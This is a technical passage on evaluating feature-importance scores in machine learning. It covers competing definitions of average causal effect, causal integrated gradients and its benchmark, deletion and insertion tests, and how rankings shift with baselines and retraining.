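Sampling cannot guarantee that fixing a set of features always preserves the output. If 1,000 random draws all preserve it, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Suppose the output equals x₁ unless 20 other bits are all 1, in which case it is 0. With x₁ held at 1 and the others drawn as fair bits, the output is 0 about once in a million draws, so a sampling method will almost certainly accept x₁ alone as sufficient. If the example has x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, a logic-based method will also fix one of the zeros, so that the 20 bits can't all be 1.

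Under the strict definition, a single exception can enlarge the explanation, even if that combination of feature values never occurs in practice. Each check can also take exponential time in the worst case, which makes large networks difficult to analyze. Watson and colleagues note that logic-based methods typically search only part of the space and accept approximate solutions to keep the computation manageable. An approximate solution may lose the guarantee, so the analyst needs to know whether the solver ruled out every exception or only failed to find one.

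## Checking a score before relying on it

Papers use the same name for different quantities, so anyone deciding whether to accept a reported importance score should first find its formula. They can then check whether the method gives the right answer in cases where that answer is known, and whether calculating the score again gives a similar result.

### One name, several formulas

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, trained a network to select the k patches of an image that matter most to a classifier. They define

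individual causal effect = P(y | the k selected patches) − P(y | k random patches)

where y is the class and the rest of the image is blank in both terms. They call the average over all validation images the average causal effect, or ACE. This figure rates a way of choosing patches and is not the effect of any one input. For pictures of T-shirts and shoes, eight patches chosen by Grad-CAM scored −0.196. The negative sign means that these patches supported the class less than eight random patches did. They may still have raised its probability.

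The ACE can also fall as a selection improves. When Panda and colleagues increased their own method's selection from six patches to eight, the classifier's agreement with its original predictions rose from 95.6% to 97.8%, but the ACE fell from 0.193 to 0.163. This happened because random patches also work better when there are more of them. If a method selected all 49 patches, its ACE would be 0.

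Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, use the name for a measure of how much an intervention changes the output of a group of layers. They replace some features of an input x with a baseline value to get x′, convert the group's outputs to probabilities g(x) and g(x′), and compute

ACE = the mean of |g(x) − g(x′)| × KL(g(x′) ‖ g(x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The measure cannot capture the direction of an effect because neither of its factors can be negative, although the paper says that it does.

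Suppose there are two classes, and replacing a feature lowers the probability of the first from 0.9 to 0.6 in one example and raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 in another. The ordinary average causal effect is 0. The two divergences are 0.31 and 0.23, which average 0.27, so this ACE is 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.08. The paper also describes the difference g(x) − g(x′) as only the *sign* of the change, which would make the first factor 1 and the ACE 0.27.

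| Quantity called ACE | Can it be negative? | What a value of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in output when an input switches from a to a′ | Yes | No effect, or effects that cancel |
| Selected patches compared with random patches | Yes | The selection is no better than chance on average |
| Weighted divergence between layer outputs | No | The outputs never changed |

### Causal integrated gradients

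Known effects are rare in real data, so researchers usually simulate them. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, did this to test a version of integrated gradients for inputs that cause one another. Their method needs a causal graph of the inputs and has four steps:

1. For each input with causes among the other inputs, fit a model that predicts it from its direct causes.
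2. Move all the inputs along a straight line from the baseline to the example, as in ordinary integrated gradients.
3. At each step, divide an input's movement into the part that its causes predict and the remainder.
4. Credit the input with the change in output due to its own remainder (the direct effect) and with the change due to the movement it produces in other inputs (the indirect effect).

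The basic version follows effects through one intermediate input, and an extension follows them through two. In both, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, apart from a small numerical error.

In the earlier example, x₂ = 2x₁ + u and f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If x₁ = 1 and u = 2, then x₂ = 4 and the output is 5. With a baseline of zeros, x₁ adds 1 to the output directly and 2 through x₂, so it scores 3. x₂ scores the remaining 2.

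### The benchmark and its results

As the true answer, Michiels and colleagues used a conditional average effect. For input i, it is

E[f | do(xᵢ = its value in the example), other roots] − E[f | do(xᵢ = its baseline), other roots]

A root is an input with no causes among the other inputs. The other roots keep their values from the example. The remaining inputs respond through the graph, and the calculation averages over their random noise. The quantity therefore lies between an individual and an average effect. These effects may not add up to the change in output, so the benchmark compares only the rankings of the inputs, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

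The researchers generated five random causal graphs for each size tested, from 100 to 1,000 inputs. Each input with causes followed a linear equation, a hyperbolic tangent or an equation with an interaction between two causes, plus noise. The target was a random linear combination of 20% of the inputs, plus noise. They trained a lasso regression to predict the target and explained 100 predictions per graph with several methods. These included conditional SHAP, which computes the conditional Shapley values described earlier (here assuming Gaussian inputs), and causal Shapley values, which are computed by setting the fixed inputs by intervention and letting the others respond through the graph.

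On the root inputs, causal integrated gradients had a nearly perfect correlation with the true effects, and causal Shapley values correlated almost as well. Conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients also had the highest correlation over all inputs. A variant that averaged over ten baselines did worse on the same computing budget, because that budget allowed only ten steps per baseline instead of 100.

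The new method took minutes where the two Shapley methods took hours, although ordinary integrated gradients remained the fastest. Doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the running time of both sampled causal Shapley values and the new method as run in the benchmark, so the new method is faster by a large constant factor. If each input has only a few causes, doubling the inputs only doubles the running time of a more efficient version of the new method. The Shapley methods used fewer samples on graphs of 464 or more inputs, which may have made them less accurate there.

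### What the benchmark leaves untested

The tested model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, its output has no kinks and cannot level off, and its inputs do not interact within the model. The benchmark therefore tests how well a method passes credit along a causal graph, but not how well it explains a nonlinear network. In the main test, the method received both the true graph and the true equations linking the inputs. Learning the equations from data, with the true graph still given, made little difference to the correlations.

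Comparing only root inputs also favours the new method. In a linear system, a root's score equals its conditional average effect exactly, provided the method follows every route through the graph. For other inputs the two quantities differ, as the example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4 shows:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional average effect | 3 | 4 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 3 | 2 |
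| Causal Shapley values | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 1 | 4 |

Only causal integrated gradients ranks the inputs in the wrong order here, because it counts the part of x₂ that x₁ caused toward x₁. Despite such cases, it had the best correlation in the simulations, but which method is best depends on which effect is chosen as the truth.

Michiels and colleagues did apply the method to neural networks, using data on gene activity. In simulated cells, they checked whether it ranked the genes that drive the simulation above the others. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and an ideal one 100, it scored 97.8. They then damaged the part of the causal graph that links these driving genes:

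| Share of links changed | Links removed | Links reversed | False links added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

A reversed link does far more harm than an extra one, probably because the fitted equations give a false link almost no weight.

On real blood cells treated with interferon, an immune signal, which method did best depended on what the gene rankings were checked against. The new method ranked genes that regulate the response higher than its two competitors did. But 94–100% of the competitors' top ten genes changed in activity after treatment, compared with 34–52% of the new method's. The researchers explain that regulators often change little themselves, which is plausible. Neither comparison measures effects on the network's output, and the researchers state that the method is not meant for finding faults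 in a model.

### Deletion and insertion tests

When the true effects are unknown, researchers often use two tests introduced with RISE, the method based on random masks. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and plots the predicted probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. A small area under the curve counts as good. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area counts as good.

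Suppose three patches contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a total output of 1. Deleting them in that order gives outputs of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.33. Deleting them in the opposite order gives 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and an area of 0.67.

The first step of the deletion test measures an individual causal effect. If the score came from the same replacement, this step repeats that measurement. In an additive function like this one, sorting the patches by their individual effects always gives the best possible result. The test adds information only when inputs interact. For example, it can reveal that the scores missed two patches when either one is enough, as with the inputs of OR.

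Diallo and colleagues used a similar test to measure their method's reliability. They altered the features it had marked as important and counted how many predictions changed. But their method selects features because altering them changes the network's outputs, so it had an advantage in this test over methods that work differently.

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) built a method called SHAPE to expose weaknesses in the insertion and deletion tests. SHAPE scores a pixel by the average fall in the class probability over random masks that hide it. They used 6,000 masks, each made from a 7 × 7 grid whose cells stayed visible with a probability of 0.1. They compared SHAPE with three other methods on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A better method should have a higher insertion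 score and a lower deletion score.

| Network and test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| ResNet101, insertion | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| ResNet101, deletion | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| VGG16, insertion | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.101 |

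SHAPE beat both versions of Grad-CAM on every measurement and beat RISE on three of the six. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues found most of SHAPE's maps impossible to interpret, with patches of importance scattered across the image. They conclude that the tests can't replace human judgement. They judged the maps themselves, without a user study, and don't report the number of test images or margins of error.

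Their conclusion also confuses whether people can understand a map with whether the map is accurate. A map that people find confusing may still accurately describe what the network responds to. The table supports a different criticism, that the tests favour methods that hide parts of the image, as the tests themselves do. RISE and SHAPE both work this way, and they took the top two places in every row.

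RISE and SHAPE are nearly the same measure. Suppose each mask shows a pixel with probability p, the mean output over all masks is m, and the mean output when the pixel is visible is r, which is its RISE score. The mean output when the pixel is hidden must be (m − pr)/(1 − p). SHAPE subtracts this from the original output, so a pixel's SHAPE score rises with its RISE score. With the same large enough set of masks, the two methods would rank the pixels identically. The differences in the table must come from details such as the mask settings and sampling error.

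A deletion test is fairer if its replacement was not used to compute the scores. For instance, if the scores were computed by blacking out patches, the test could blur them instead.

### Agreement between methods

Several methods may give similar scores because they share the same flaw. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared scores with the measured effects of interventions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They scored the model's internal features instead of its inputs. They obtained these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. They trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of the features and scored those features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method. Then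 they changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's predictions between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects. Some of the disagreement with the measured effects may come from the comparison rather than the methods themselves, because the scores explained the small classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself.

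They also compared SHAP scores for single sentences with scores averaged over many sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the averaged scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the size of the effects, compared with 0.08 for the single-sentence scores. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.44 for the averaged scores and 0.09 for the single-sentence scores. An averaged score can therefore indicate which features tend to matter and still be a poor predictor of what changing one of them will do in a particular case.

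In another test, they edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, it did so only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. They avoided using the original sentence as SHAP's baseline because that would have made the scores proportional to the changes the scores were supposed to detect.

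### Whether the ranking would change

Average effects estimated from a sample of examples have a margin of error, which can put inputs in the wrong order. Suppose two inputs have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.08, and the difference between their individual effects has a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 examples, the standard error of the average difference is 0.04, and the ranking is wrong in about 31% of samples. With 10,000 examples, it is almost never wrong. An analyst who has kept the individual effects can check a ranking without running the network again, by randomly resampling the examples many times and counting how often the order changes.

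The result also depends on which features are tested. When Xie and Al-Moubayed tested all 116 features, some associations between scores and measured effects remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, but none did when they tested random sets of 20 features with ten different seeds.

Retraining a network can change its importance scores, because networks with similar accuracy can use their inputs differently. Michiels and colleagues repeated the interferon experiment with five training seeds and measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied. For genes at the top of the regulatory network, the typical standard deviation was 11 percentage points for causal integrated gradients, 13 for ordinary integrated gradients and 19 for DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. It would be 28 if the rankings from different runs were unrelated. In a list of 6,941 genes,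 11 points is more than 700 places. The rankings from causal integrated gradients may have varied least partly because the method's causal graph stayed the same in every run.

**Changing the baseline.** The choice of baseline affects the scores of both image patches and internal features. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the ranking of image patches changed with the fill colour. About 87% of the feature values in GPT-2 were zero, so the simple gradient method would have scored them all 0 with a baseline of zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the mean as the baseline instead.

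Changing the input distribution can change which input has the larger average effect, even when the network stays the same. For f = ab, the average effect of raising either input by 1 is the mean of the other. If a averages 2 and b averages 5, a has the larger effect. If a averages 6 and b averages 3, b has the larger effect. An individual effect does not depend on the population, so a change in the distribution affects only how many other examples resemble the one tested.

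### What a report must state

| Fact | Error that its absence allows |
|---|---|
| The formula, including the order of subtraction | Mistaking a comparison with random patches for an input's effect, or reading a decrease as an increase |
| The output and its scale | Dismissing a small change in probability that is large on the log-odds scale |
| The new value and the baseline or filling | Treating a ranking as a property of the network when another replacement would reverse it |
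| What the other inputs do | Mistaking a direct effect for a total effect, or crediting an input that the network ignores |
| For an average effect: the population, the number of examples and the margin of error | Applying a ranking to a group in which it is reversed, or trusting an order that arose by chance |
| For an average effect: the spread of the individual effects | Discarding an input whose positive and negative effects cancel |
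| For an individual effect: the example, and the random seed if the network uses one | Generalising from an unusual case, or mistaking random variation for an effect |
| The trained network, and whether the ranking survives retraining | Presenting an accident of one training run as a fact about the task |
| Whether the calculation was direct or approximate | Accepting an effect of zero from a formula that missed a kink in the function |
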